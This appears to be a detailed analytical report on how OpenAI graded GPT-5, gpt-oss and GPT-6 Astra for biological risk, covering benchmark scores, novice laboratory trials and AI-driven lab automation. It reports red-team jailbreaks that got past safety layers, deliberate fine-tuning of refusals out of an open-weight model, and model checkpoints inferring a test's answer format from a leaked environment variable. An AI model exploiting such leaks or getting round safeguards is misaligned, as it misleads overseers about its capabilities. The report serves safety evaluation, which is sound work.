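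GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High and offered through its API, the service that lets outside developers build a model into their own products. OpenAI often cannot tell whether a dangerous question sent through the API comes from the developer or one of the developer's customers. OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each user, so that it can block one person without cutting off the developer. If dangerous requests continued and a developer still declined to use the identifier, OpenAI could withdraw the developer's access.

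### How gpt-5-thinking compared with o3

On most tests, gpt-5-thinking did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had judged below High in April. o3 still had the best score on tacit knowledge, where gpt-5-thinking beat a strong individual expert but not the expert consensus. ChatGPT Agent kept the best score on ProtocolQA, where gpt-5-thinking fell short of the median expert. On the virology test, which OpenAI had just moved to the harder format, all the models beat the typical expert's 22.1%. On TroubleshootingBench, which was new that month, gpt-5-thinking scored highest, one percentage point above o3.

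SecureBio got similar results from its own tests, running each one ten times.

| SecureBio test | gpt-5-thinking | Non-refusing version | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, with images | 41.4% | 37.7% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Virology, text only | 46.0% | 40.6% | 44.8% | None given |
| Human pathogens | 53.7% | 42.9% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 48.0% | 48.2% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
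| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 46.6% | 44.1% | None given |

Both models easily beat the human experts, who answered questions matched to their specialties. The non-refusing version of gpt-5-thinking scored below the released version on four of the five tests, including a gap of almost 11 points on human pathogens.

SecureBio also set longer tasks, some of which a model carries out with software tools. With its safeguards on, gpt-5-thinking refused all of them. Without safeguards, it scored close to o3. It was slightly lower on designing DNA fragments (0.975 against a perfect 1.000), higher on a harder version of the same task (0.58 against 0.49), and almost level on a long virology design problem. CAISI, the renamed US government AI institute, and UK AISI also tested the model's biological and chemical capabilities, but OpenAI did not publish those results.

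OpenAI reused the monitors from ChatGPT Agent without repeating the tests, and it again relied on the July quizzes on abrin and anthrax. The only novice data in the GPT-5 card therefore came from a different product with its safeguards on. OpenAI also commissioned new attacks on the model from nineteen testers with PhDs in biology. They spent about 380 hours on the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, three of which produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for developing a weapon. The monitor would have blocked those three. UK AISI found one jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the card.

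### What OpenAI reported about Critical

OpenAI mentions the Critical tier only once in its biology assessment of GPT-5, in its standard explanation of why it tests biology first, and makes no finding on it. In July, OpenAI had reported an exercise in which specialists sought ChatGPT Agent's help in designing new threats. It reported no such exercise for GPT-5, so it published less evidence on the expert clause for that model.

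One of SecureBio's tasks is relevant to the clause on working without human intervention. It measures how well a model can program a laboratory robot to do a common job in molecular biology. The non-refusing version of gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human baseline both scored 0.22, and OpenAI described the result as partial support for automation. METR estimated that gpt-5-thinking had a 50% chance of completing software tasks lasting about two and a quarter hours, up from an hour and a half for o3. Neither result suggests that the model was close to engineering a pathogen alone, though OpenAI's later laboratory projects with GPT-5 test this clause more directly.

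### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

Two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models that anyone can download, run privately and retrain. Most of the safeguards OpenAI built for ChatGPT Agent don't work on such models, because monitoring and bans require OpenAI to run the service, and an attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI also cannot withdraw the models once people have downloaded them.

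Testing only the released version would therefore have revealed little about the risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model, as released, stayed below the indicative thresholds for High. OpenAI then tested whether a skilled attacker could raise it to High by training it further.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI took the role of that attacker. The attacker was assumed to have strong technical skills, relevant data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but not the means to build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused. It then trained the model to search the web better and to answer biology questions, with extra practice at finding errors in protocols,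 the model's weakest area.

The retrained gpt-oss-120b was very good at written questions about biology but still fell short of human experts at correcting protocols. It scored one percentage point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge but lower on OpenAI's other tests. On SecureBio's tests it was about level with o3 on average, although SecureBio judged it less reliable and less thorough. Wallace and colleagues also had the model answer the tacit knowledge questions many times and took the most common answer, but this made no difference, although the same method had brought o1 level with experts on cloning questions. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High even after the retraining.

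METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent. One change was a new protocol-debugging test, apparently TroubleshootingBench, based on unpublished material.

OpenAI also checked whether the release would give the public a more dangerous open model than those already available. It compared the retrained gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that on most tests at least one of the three came close. OpenAI had not retrained those models, so the comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Comparing a model with existing ones is reasonable before a release, but it doesn't affect the grade, because High is defined by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021.

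OpenAI's two August decisions are hard to reconcile. The retrained gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 or slightly less so, and Wallace and colleagues interpreted its scores by comparison with o3, which was below High. gpt-5-thinking was also about as capable as o3, but OpenAI treated it as High.

Some differences between the models support different treatment. OpenAI's main reason for precaution with gpt-5-thinking was that it expected to improve the model, whereas it had already raised gpt-oss's capabilities as far as it thought an attacker could. gpt-oss also cannot read images, so it is less useful to someone looking at a failed experiment. But a High label would have had very different consequences for the two models, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-5 but had no safeguards that would have made a High open-weight model fit for release. An open model also stays available while people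 get better at using it, which is a reason to be more cautious with gpt-oss than with GPT-5.

### A provisional decision becomes the default

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it said it was "continuing to treat" the reasoning version as High. According to its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI still had no definitive evidence and considered its models on the cusp. OpenAI no longer mentioned readiness for future updates. GPT-5.2 scored lower than earlier models on the tacit knowledge questions because it refused more of them, but with refusals counted as correct it reached 83%, above the 80% consensus. On ProtocolQA it was still below the median expert.

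By April 2026, when it released GPT-5.5, OpenAI had dropped both caveats. It wrote that it was treating the launch as High and did not say how strong the evidence was. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version that uses much more computation for each answer, scored 81.67% on tacit knowledge without adjustment for refusals. All the models remained below 54% on ProtocolQA. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 ranked at or near the top of the models it had tested on expert-level biology and outscored all its human experts. CAISI tested how much the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase over the non-refusing GPT-5.

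By then OpenAI also had tests of design ability, which are closer to the expert clause of Critical, with thresholds set in advance. In one, the model has to pick out a working protein from five similar candidates. OpenAI set 50% as the level for concern, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% even with four attempts at each problem. A random guess at one protein would be right 20% of the time, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many of the five worked, which probably explains part of this failure. In another test, GPT-5.5's DNA designs beat those of a free program about 14% of the time, against a threshold of 80%. OpenAI still did not say that GPT-5.5 was below Critical in biology, although it said so for cybersecurity in the same card.

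Less than two weeks later, OpenAI treated one of its fast models as High for the first time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored below the 36.4% expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench and passed 80% on tacit knowledge only when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI cited test scores to justify treating the model as High in cybersecurity but gave no reason for doing so in biology. By July, High had become the starting assumption for a new model. That month, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the fastest and cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

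OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version of GPT-5.5 that has extra training in the life sciences and is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) states that the model's biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" and fell below the threshold for Critical. The statement about High may mean only that the model's scores passed the indicative thresholds, because OpenAI also wrote that it was "treating" the launch as High. All the tests OpenAI reported to support the grade were automated, and none involved novices.

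### A laboratory trial with novices

The best direct evidence on High comes from outside OpenAI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. OpenAI made its first two High designations during the trial. Luca Righetti, who had objected to OpenAI's reliance on written tests for o1, was one of the paper's senior authors.

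The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many of them fit OpenAI's description of a novice. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. They received objectives but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

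The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. OpenAI's models included o3 from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. For the other group, the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. This brought that group closer to the 2021 baseline in OpenAI's definition than unrestricted internet access today would have.

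| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks (the main measure) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| The same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

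Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on the main measure. Few people in either group succeeded, so the confidence interval is wide. The data are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

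The other measures mostly favour AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The pooled estimate of the chance that AI helps with a typical task is about 86%, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

The chat records suggest that AI did not help more partly because the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong, and a novice may not have known enough to notice. The models did give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture, and people in that group who used AI more did no better at growing cells.

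Novices gained far more from AI when all the work was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a fourfold gain in accuracy, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The low end of that confidence interval almost equals the high end of the laboratory study's, though the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's four tests for High are much more like the computer tasks, so a model could pass them and still help only modestly in a laboratory. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, which suggests that people could get more from the same models with practice.

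### What the trial can show about High and Critical

The trial does not settle whether the models of mid-2025 were High, a tier with no minimum success rate. At the upper end of the confidence interval, AI would raise the success rate from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. The tasks were easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. But participants had only about 156 hours, and a determined attacker could take much longer.

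The result is even harder to apply to later models. If the study had found a clear benefit in 2025, that finding would probably have held for newer models, which are unlikely to be less helpful to a novice if their safeguards are off. But the absence of a clear benefit may not hold, because a better model or a more skilled user could succeed where these failed. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case. They also point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which were among the problems that held their participants back. When they published in February 2026, OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-5.2.

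The gap between written tests and laboratory work is more likely to last. Models available during the trial already beat most experts on SecureBio's virology questions, yet nearly everyone who used them failed to complete the central tasks. GPT-5.5's high scores on similar questions are therefore weak evidence that it would help novices in the laboratory. OpenAI had stopped saying that it lacked definitive evidence by April, two months after the largest public trial of this kind failed to provide it.

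The trial has almost no bearing on whether a model meets the Critical threshold, because the participants were novices, the genetic sequence was known and people did all the laboratory work. The models' mistakes with DNA sequences are slight evidence that they were weak at design, but an expert would catch many of the errors that misled a novice.

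## GPT-5 in the laboratory and the clause on work without human intervention

In the Active Site trial, people did all the laboratory work. The second clause of Critical covers a model using connected equipment to make a biological threat by itself. OpenAI's own evidence on this comes mainly from a few computer tasks in the o3-mini card and two laboratory projects that it published as research rather than in its system cards.

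### The tool-use tasks of January 2025

For the o3-mini card, OpenAI gave models a computer interface and jobs that a human laboratory assistant would normally do. It published results for three: using AlphaFold, finding a virus's genome in a public database, and ordering DNA from a commercial supplier. Ranger, a software-testing company, built one of the set-ups, which let models work through a web browser. The table shows some of the 16 combinations of model and set-up.

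| Model and set-up | AlphaFold | Finding a genome | Ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, Ranger's browser | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Ranger's browser | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| o3-mini, non-refusing, Ranger's browser | 0% | 92% | 92% |
| o3-mini, released, Ranger's browser | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| o3-mini, either version, without Ranger's browser | 0% | 100% | 0% |

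OpenAI concluded that models "cannot yet fully automate" such work. Only the fine-tuned GPT-4o ever completed the AlphaFold task, and no combination completed all three tasks.

The conclusion was sound, but the scores depend heavily on the set-up. GPT-4 Turbo ordered DNA every time, while the newer GPT-4o succeeded one time in ten. No model placed an order without Ranger's browser. On the genome task, the released o1-preview scored 100% and the non-refusing version scored 0%. Some of the zeros therefore probably reflect a poor interface or poor elicitation, and better software might have produced better results with the same models.

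The figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote that each one is a success rate over ten attempts, but the results include 17%, 83% and 92%, which are impossible with ten attempts but would fit twelve. It also labelled the figures "pass@10", which usually means the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Its worked example of a successful genome search came from o1-mini, which scored 0% on that task.

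Each task covered one step that a model could do entirely on a computer. OpenAI gave a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control remotely, as an example of something a model might connect to, but none of the three tasks used one. Success at such basic steps would have shown very little, but failure was still good evidence against Critical, because a model that cannot reliably run the software or order the materials cannot complete a whole project.

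### Red Queen Bio: the model proposes and people do the work

OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, that tested whether GPT-5 could improve a laboratory method by trial and error. The method was molecular cloning, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copy it. The team used a gene for a harmless fluorescent protein. Cloning suited the experiment because each round took a day or two and gave a clear measure of success, the number of correct copies from a fixed amount of DNA.

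GPT-5 chose the variants to test. For the joining stage, it proposed eight to ten in each of five rounds, receiving the best results of one round before proposing the next. For the stage in which DNA enters the bacteria, it proposed 13 at once. OpenAI fixed the prompts in advance and allowed no human input beyond clarifying questions.

The best changes together produced 79 times as many verified copies as the standard method. Most of that gain, a factor of 36, came from a simple change in preparing the bacteria, and other researchers had already published a similar idea. The more inventive change improved the result 2.6-fold by adding two proteins that, as far as OpenAI knows, nobody had used together in this way. OpenAI doesn't expect the new method to compete with the standard one for most purposes. Several other variants looked good at first but did less well when the team retested them.

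OpenAI wrote that the "only human intervention" was that scientists carried out the protocols and uploaded the data. That intervention included all the physical work in the main experiment. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) described the same division of labour, with the model suggesting changes and human scientists testing them.

In a smaller trial, Red Queen Bio and Robot on Rails built a system in which a language model turned plain English instructions into a robot's movements. The robot ran the standard method and the best variant from GPT-5's first round. The variant beat the standard method by a factor of 2.13, close to the 2.39 that people obtained, so the robot's results could be used to compare protocols. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as people did. OpenAI thought its liquid handling, temperature control and the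 finer points of manual technique needed work. The builders had also tuned the robot for this family of protocols, so the trial does not show that it could run an unfamiliar one.

### Ginkgo Bioworks: robots run the experiments

Robots did far more of the work in OpenAI's next project. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory in Boston run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The task was to make a harmless fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible, using the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells.

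GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture. Software checked that the laboratory could physically run the design, robots prepared the mixtures and measured the protein, and the results went back to the model. In six rounds over six months, the system tested 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates. GPT-5 also wrote notes interpreting the data and proposing new ingredients, and staff bought those that were commercially available.

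The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published method, and yielded 27% more of it. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the published method. Ginkgo had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. The $698 cost comes from the published paper, so it reflects another team's materials as well as its recipe.

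People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo staff wrote all the instructions that the robots followed, prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines, and reformulated some ingredients that the equipment dispensed badly. They also ran by hand the small-tube tests behind the $422 figure. Smith and colleagues say they chose not to have GPT-5 write the robots' instructions so that it would concentrate on the biology. The project therefore doesn't show whether the model could have written them.

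GPT-5 made few serious mistakes in the experiments that went ahead. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates, one of which contained only two sugars because the model had converted units wrongly. But that count leaves out the designs the software rejected. The team had GPT-5 generate twice as many designs as needed because some failed its check.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the project covered one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee protocol improvements and handle the ingredients. However, the team tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins and detected nine of them, six in amounts large enough to see with a standard laboratory method.

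### The results against the wording of the clause

| Wording in the 2025 framework | o3-mini tasks | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo Bioworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "connected to tools and equipment" | Software and websites only | A robot, in a side trial | Yes, through software that limited its choices |
| "full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" | No, single steps | No, improvement of one technique | No, improvement of one production mixture |
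| "regulated or novel biological threat" | No | No | No |
| "without human intervention" | Yes, within each task | No, people did the physical work | No, people wrote robot instructions and handled materials |

The Ginkgo project came closest to meeting the clause. It showed that a model can design experiments, learn from the results and improve a biological process over months, with robots doing most of the repetitive work. Smith and colleagues believe that reasoning models and automated laboratories can together perform "all steps of routine scientific discovery", but they claimed to have demonstrated only one real scientific task, repeated optimization. This is narrower than the full cycle in OpenAI's definition. GPT-5 started with a working process and a stock of suitable materials. It didn't have to plan a project from nothing, obtain everything the project needed or move from one kind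 of laboratory work to another.

Both projects also suited a model working in a loop, because feedback was fairly quick and each had a number to improve. GPT-5's results are weaker evidence about how well it would handle an experiment that fails for no obvious reason, where a scientist has to work out what went wrong before there is anything to optimize.

OpenAI deliberately avoided dangerous material. For the Red Queen Bio project, it said it chose a benign system and limited the task because better biological reasoning has security implications. Any responsible test of this clause must use a harmless substitute. Cloning and protein production are general techniques, so improvements in them could carry over to harmful work. But a substitute is convincing only if it is about as long and varied as the harmful work it represents, and neither project was.

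"Without human intervention" is the hardest part to apply. On a strict reading, a model stays below Critical if it needs a technician to refill a machine, however little the technician knows. Even the DNA order in the o3-mini tasks would, if real, rely on people at the supplier. A looser reading would count only people who contribute skill or judgment. Ginkgo's staff contributed both, so GPT-5 doesn't meet the requirement on either reading, but a later system might need only unskilled help and so meet it only on the looser one.

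The framework doesn't settle which reading is right. In the 2025 version, OpenAI explained the danger of Critical biological capability only as the spread of the ability to create a severe novel threat, and gave no separate reason for including a model that makes a known, regulated agent unaided. If the concern is that an attacker would no longer need skilled helpers, as OpenAI's 2023 remarks about access and automation suggest, the looser reading makes more sense.

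### What later system cards test

OpenAI said both laboratory projects might have implications for biosecurity under the Preparedness Framework. It did not set a threshold for either project or say what they meant for GPT-5's grade.

The three main 2026 cards with evidence about Critical include no OpenAI test dedicated to this clause. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI listed seven biological and chemical evaluations, covering troubleshooting, laboratory knowledge, biochemistry and the design of proteins and DNA. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, it listed six, also on knowledge, troubleshooting and design, and reported that the model fell below the Critical threshold. None of these thirteen evaluations had a model run laboratory equipment or carry a project from start to finish.

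In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI restated the clause on work without human intervention but described all its Critical tests, including two it was retiring, as tests of "novel design". It named creative ideation and the design of new pathogens among the important bottlenecks to reaching Critical. In the four tests it kept, the laboratory results already exist and the models only have to predict them.

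Testing design ability makes sense for novel threats, because a model that cannot design one cannot complete the full cycle of making one, with or without robots. But the clause also covers regulated threats, which already exist, so a model would not need to invent anything to make one. Low scores on design tests are therefore only indirect evidence about regulated threats. OpenAI's troubleshooting tests for High are more relevant to these, but they involve only written answers.

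The stronger argument that Astra does not meet the clause is that a model could make a known agent on its own only with equipment that does the whole job without skilled staff. Neither of OpenAI's published projects had such equipment. Both projects used GPT-5, however, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that it was expanding its assessment to "additional risk pathways" but did not specify whether these included automation.

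### How much of the gap automation closes

Some outside evidence suggests that the computer-based part of the gap is closing. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, includes programming a liquid-handling robot, a task that also appears in AI companies' system cards. In OpenAI's GPT-5 card, the non-refusing model scored below the human baseline on SecureBio's test of this skill. *ABC-Bench* compared eight leading models with 175 hours of work by human experts and found that agents matched or exceeded the experts overall. The researchers also checked one of the tasks in a real laboratory.

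This bears directly on the Ginkgo project, where people wrote every robot instruction. If agents can now write these instructions as well as specialists, one of the skilled human contributions becomes easier to replace. But *ABC-Bench* measures separate tasks, and a high average does not show that an agent can link them into a long project or recover when a machine fails. A script-writing test also does not cover preparing materials or correcting physical faults.

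In the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that the model did well on *ABC-Bench* without surpassing other released models. SecureBio was more concerned that the model could help expert actors with sophisticated planning, partly because SecureBio had not systematically tested how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. An expert with a laboratory can supply the manual work and judgment that automation still lacks, so a model could become dangerous by helping experts well before it could work alone.

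Smith and colleagues, many of whom work for Ginkgo, which developed the equipment, expect automated experiments to increasingly replace traditional laboratory work within a few years. Their forecast is about legitimate research, but the same progress would remove some of the practical obstacles that now keep models from meeting this clause. Because the definition depends on what a model can do when connected to the available equipment, its grade could then change without any change in the model, and OpenAI's tests of design would not detect that.

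## GPT-6 Astra: treated as High and ruled below Critical by test scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It found that the model met the Critical tier in cybersecurity, but in biology and chemistry it treated Astra as High as a precaution and concluded that the model "does not need to be treated as Critical". OpenAI based that conclusion on four tests aimed at the Critical tier, each with its own indicative threshold. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the four.

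The biological grade got little publicity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the launch-day summary, listed seven important things to know about the release, and the grade was not among them.

### The evidence for High

OpenAI used its four usual tests of laboratory troubleshooting and know-how.

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score | Astra, as scored | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
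| Multimodal troubleshooting virology | 31% | 55.5% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 43.5% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 84.1%, with refusals counted as correct | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.0% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passed three of the four tests with the adjustment for refusals and two without it. The difference is the tacit knowledge test, where Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16. Counting the refusals as correct raises its score to 54 out of 60, or 90%.

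Astra needed 48 correct answers to reach the 80% pass mark, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. If it had done as well on those as on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right and scored about 87%. If it had guessed blindly among the four options, it would have got about 4 right and scored 70%. Astra would therefore probably have passed, but this isn't certain, because the refused questions are presumably the most sensitive ones and Astra may know less about them. OpenAI also had a helpful-only version of Astra, which it used for some of the Critical tests. Running these 60 questions on that version would have given a measured score instead of an estimate, though the measurement would have been imperfect.

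Astra's adjusted scores on some tests are much higher than earlier models' scores, but OpenAI attributed most of the increase to safety training, which made Astra refuse more often. The unadjusted scores support this, since Astra is within about two percentage points of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, on the three tests where they can be compared. OpenAI's evidence for High was therefore about as strong in September as in July, when OpenAI also counted three passes out of four for GPT-5.6. Between those two decisions, OpenAI also treated updated versions of Sol and Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, as High.

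Two of Astra's three passes are weaker evidence than the third. OpenAI thinks the tests involved, the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated, and it is considering retiring both. It first suspected this in July, when GPT-5.6 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on both and the differences looked like noise. A saturated test can show that a model is above the threshold but not by how much.

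ProtocolQA has the opposite problem, since no model gets past its threshold. o3 with browsing scored 43% in April 2025, under looser controls on answers found online, and Astra scored at most 45%. Models have improved so much in other respects since then that the questions or the marking may partly explain the plateau. If so, the one failure among the four results is weak evidence that Astra is below High.

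### Earlier tests aimed at Critical

Until 2026, OpenAI's direct evidence about novel threats came from exercises with specialists, such as those for deep research and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI published no findings from such exercises for Astra.

OpenAI had automated tests of design ability by April 2026, when it reported the protein and DNA tests in its card for GPT-5.5. It used the same two tests for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its life sciences model. The tests may be older than the GPT-5.5 card, because OpenAI later published scores on both for GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, but it could have tested that model afterwards for comparison.

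In July, OpenAI listed both tests under the Critical threshold in its GPT-5.6 card and added a third, on packaging a virus used in gene therapy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the threshold on all three. OpenAI concluded that none of the GPT-5.6 models needed to be treated as Critical. It had not made that finding for GPT-5.5 in April. It published scores on these tests only for Sol. For cybersecurity, it explained that Sol's result also covered the two smaller models because they were less capable, but it did not explain this for biology.

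By July, OpenAI had lowered the protein threshold from 50% to 30% and raised the DNA threshold from 80% to 90%. It based the new figures on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgment of its own specialists. It reasoned that errors compound across the many steps of a biological project, so a model would make a real difference only once it succeeded fairly often at each step. Neither change affected a verdict, because every score was far below both the old and new thresholds.

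| Test | July threshold | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the working protein | 30% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA, share of wins over a free program | 90% | 12.82% | 13.82% | 16.5% | 13.7% | 11.27% |

### Why OpenAI retired two tests

OpenAI ran the protein and DNA tests one last time on Astra and explained what was wrong with them.

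Each problem in the protein test has five candidates, only one of which binds to the target. OpenAI did not tell the models that there was only one binder. It chose candidates that AlphaFold 2 had rated highly, so that a model could not succeed just by trusting that program's confidence score. When staff read the transcripts, they found that some versions of the model saved during training had worked out that only one candidate binds. The computer the models were using had an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read) whose name included "single_true".

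That leak could have ruined the test, because a model can guess once it has the information that exactly one answer is right. In July, OpenAI counted a problem as solved if any of four attempts succeeded, and four independent guesses would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. A model with no knowledge of biology could therefore have scored well above the 30% threshold for Critical. Astra evidently gained nothing from the leak, since both its released and helpful-only versions scored 0.0%. But informed guessing would have scored far higher, which shows how much the test depended on knowing the answer format, so the zeros are poor evidence about Astra's understanding of proteins.

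The DNA test had no such leak. In each of its 550 tasks, a model must turn a random sequence of 3,000 DNA letters into one that binds strongly to a particular protein. Other computer models, mainly a family called BPNet, then score the result, and OpenAI compares it with the design from a free program called Ledidi. Nobody checks the designs in a laboratory, so a model could raise its score by learning BPNet's mistakes. OpenAI expected this to become harder to distinguish from real progress in biology.

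OpenAI replaced the tests just as a stronger model arrived, though it said it had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra. Astra scored below the thresholds on both the old and new tests, so the replacement did not affect the outcome. However, the change removed the only automated Critical test in which a model had to design something, and the current four require only predictions.

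### The four current tests

OpenAI kept the gene therapy test from July and added three that use unpublished laboratory data, so models cannot have seen the answers.

| Test and measure | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra, released version | Astra, helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging, rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | No separate score |
| SHP2 function, mean R² | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
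| Coronavirus cell entry, composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid evolution, negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 11.35 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

OpenAI judged Astra on each test by the version that scored closer to the threshold. This was the helpful-only version for cell entry and phage–plasmid evolution, and the released version for SHP2.

**AAV packaging.** Adeno-associated virus (AAV) is a small virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Changes to its protein shell affect how well it packages its genetic cargo. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics developed the test, in which a model receives 5,000 variants with their measured packaging rates and predicts the rates of 1,100 others. The score is a Spearman rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the variants with the true order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a ranking unrelated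 to the truth scores about 0. A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available AI model of proteins, scores 0.288.

Astra came closest to a threshold on this test, but its score of 0.528 was no better than those of GPT-5.5 (0.528) and GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529). The similar scores suggest that all three models are reaching the limit of what standard statistical methods can extract from the 5,000 examples. The test set-up may also have limited Astra's score, because OpenAI described the test computer as having a GPU in July but only a CPU in September.

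**SHP2 function.** SHP2 is a well-studied human protein. Velocity Bio, a company that supplies measurements for drug discovery, provided data on 411 versions of it, each with a single changed amino acid. Across three sets of measurements, a model sees the results for about half of the versions and predicts the rest. Some of the altered proteins are surprisingly active, and OpenAI thinks predicting this would take advanced biological understanding. Predictions are scored by R², which is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average. Astra scored 0.40, a clear improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30.

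**Coronavirus cell entry.** An academic group measured how well the spike proteins of three bat coronaviruses let viruses enter cells through the ACE2 receptor, using versions of the receptor from 35 mammals. The group used stand-in viruses that cannot reproduce and introduced no new mutations, so the experiment carried little risk. OpenAI held back results from this experiment for models to predict and rank. It did not publish the formula for the composite score. There are at most 105 pairings of virus and receptor, so the differences of a few hundredths between models' scores may not mean much.

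**Phage–plasmid evolution.** Phages are viruses that infect bacteria, and plasmids are small rings of DNA that bacteria carry. In this experiment, phages and plasmids evolved together for 30 days while scientists sequenced them daily. At each point, the model is given the data so far and rates how likely each possible mutation is to appear later. The negative log-likelihood measures how little probability the model gave to the mutations that did appear.

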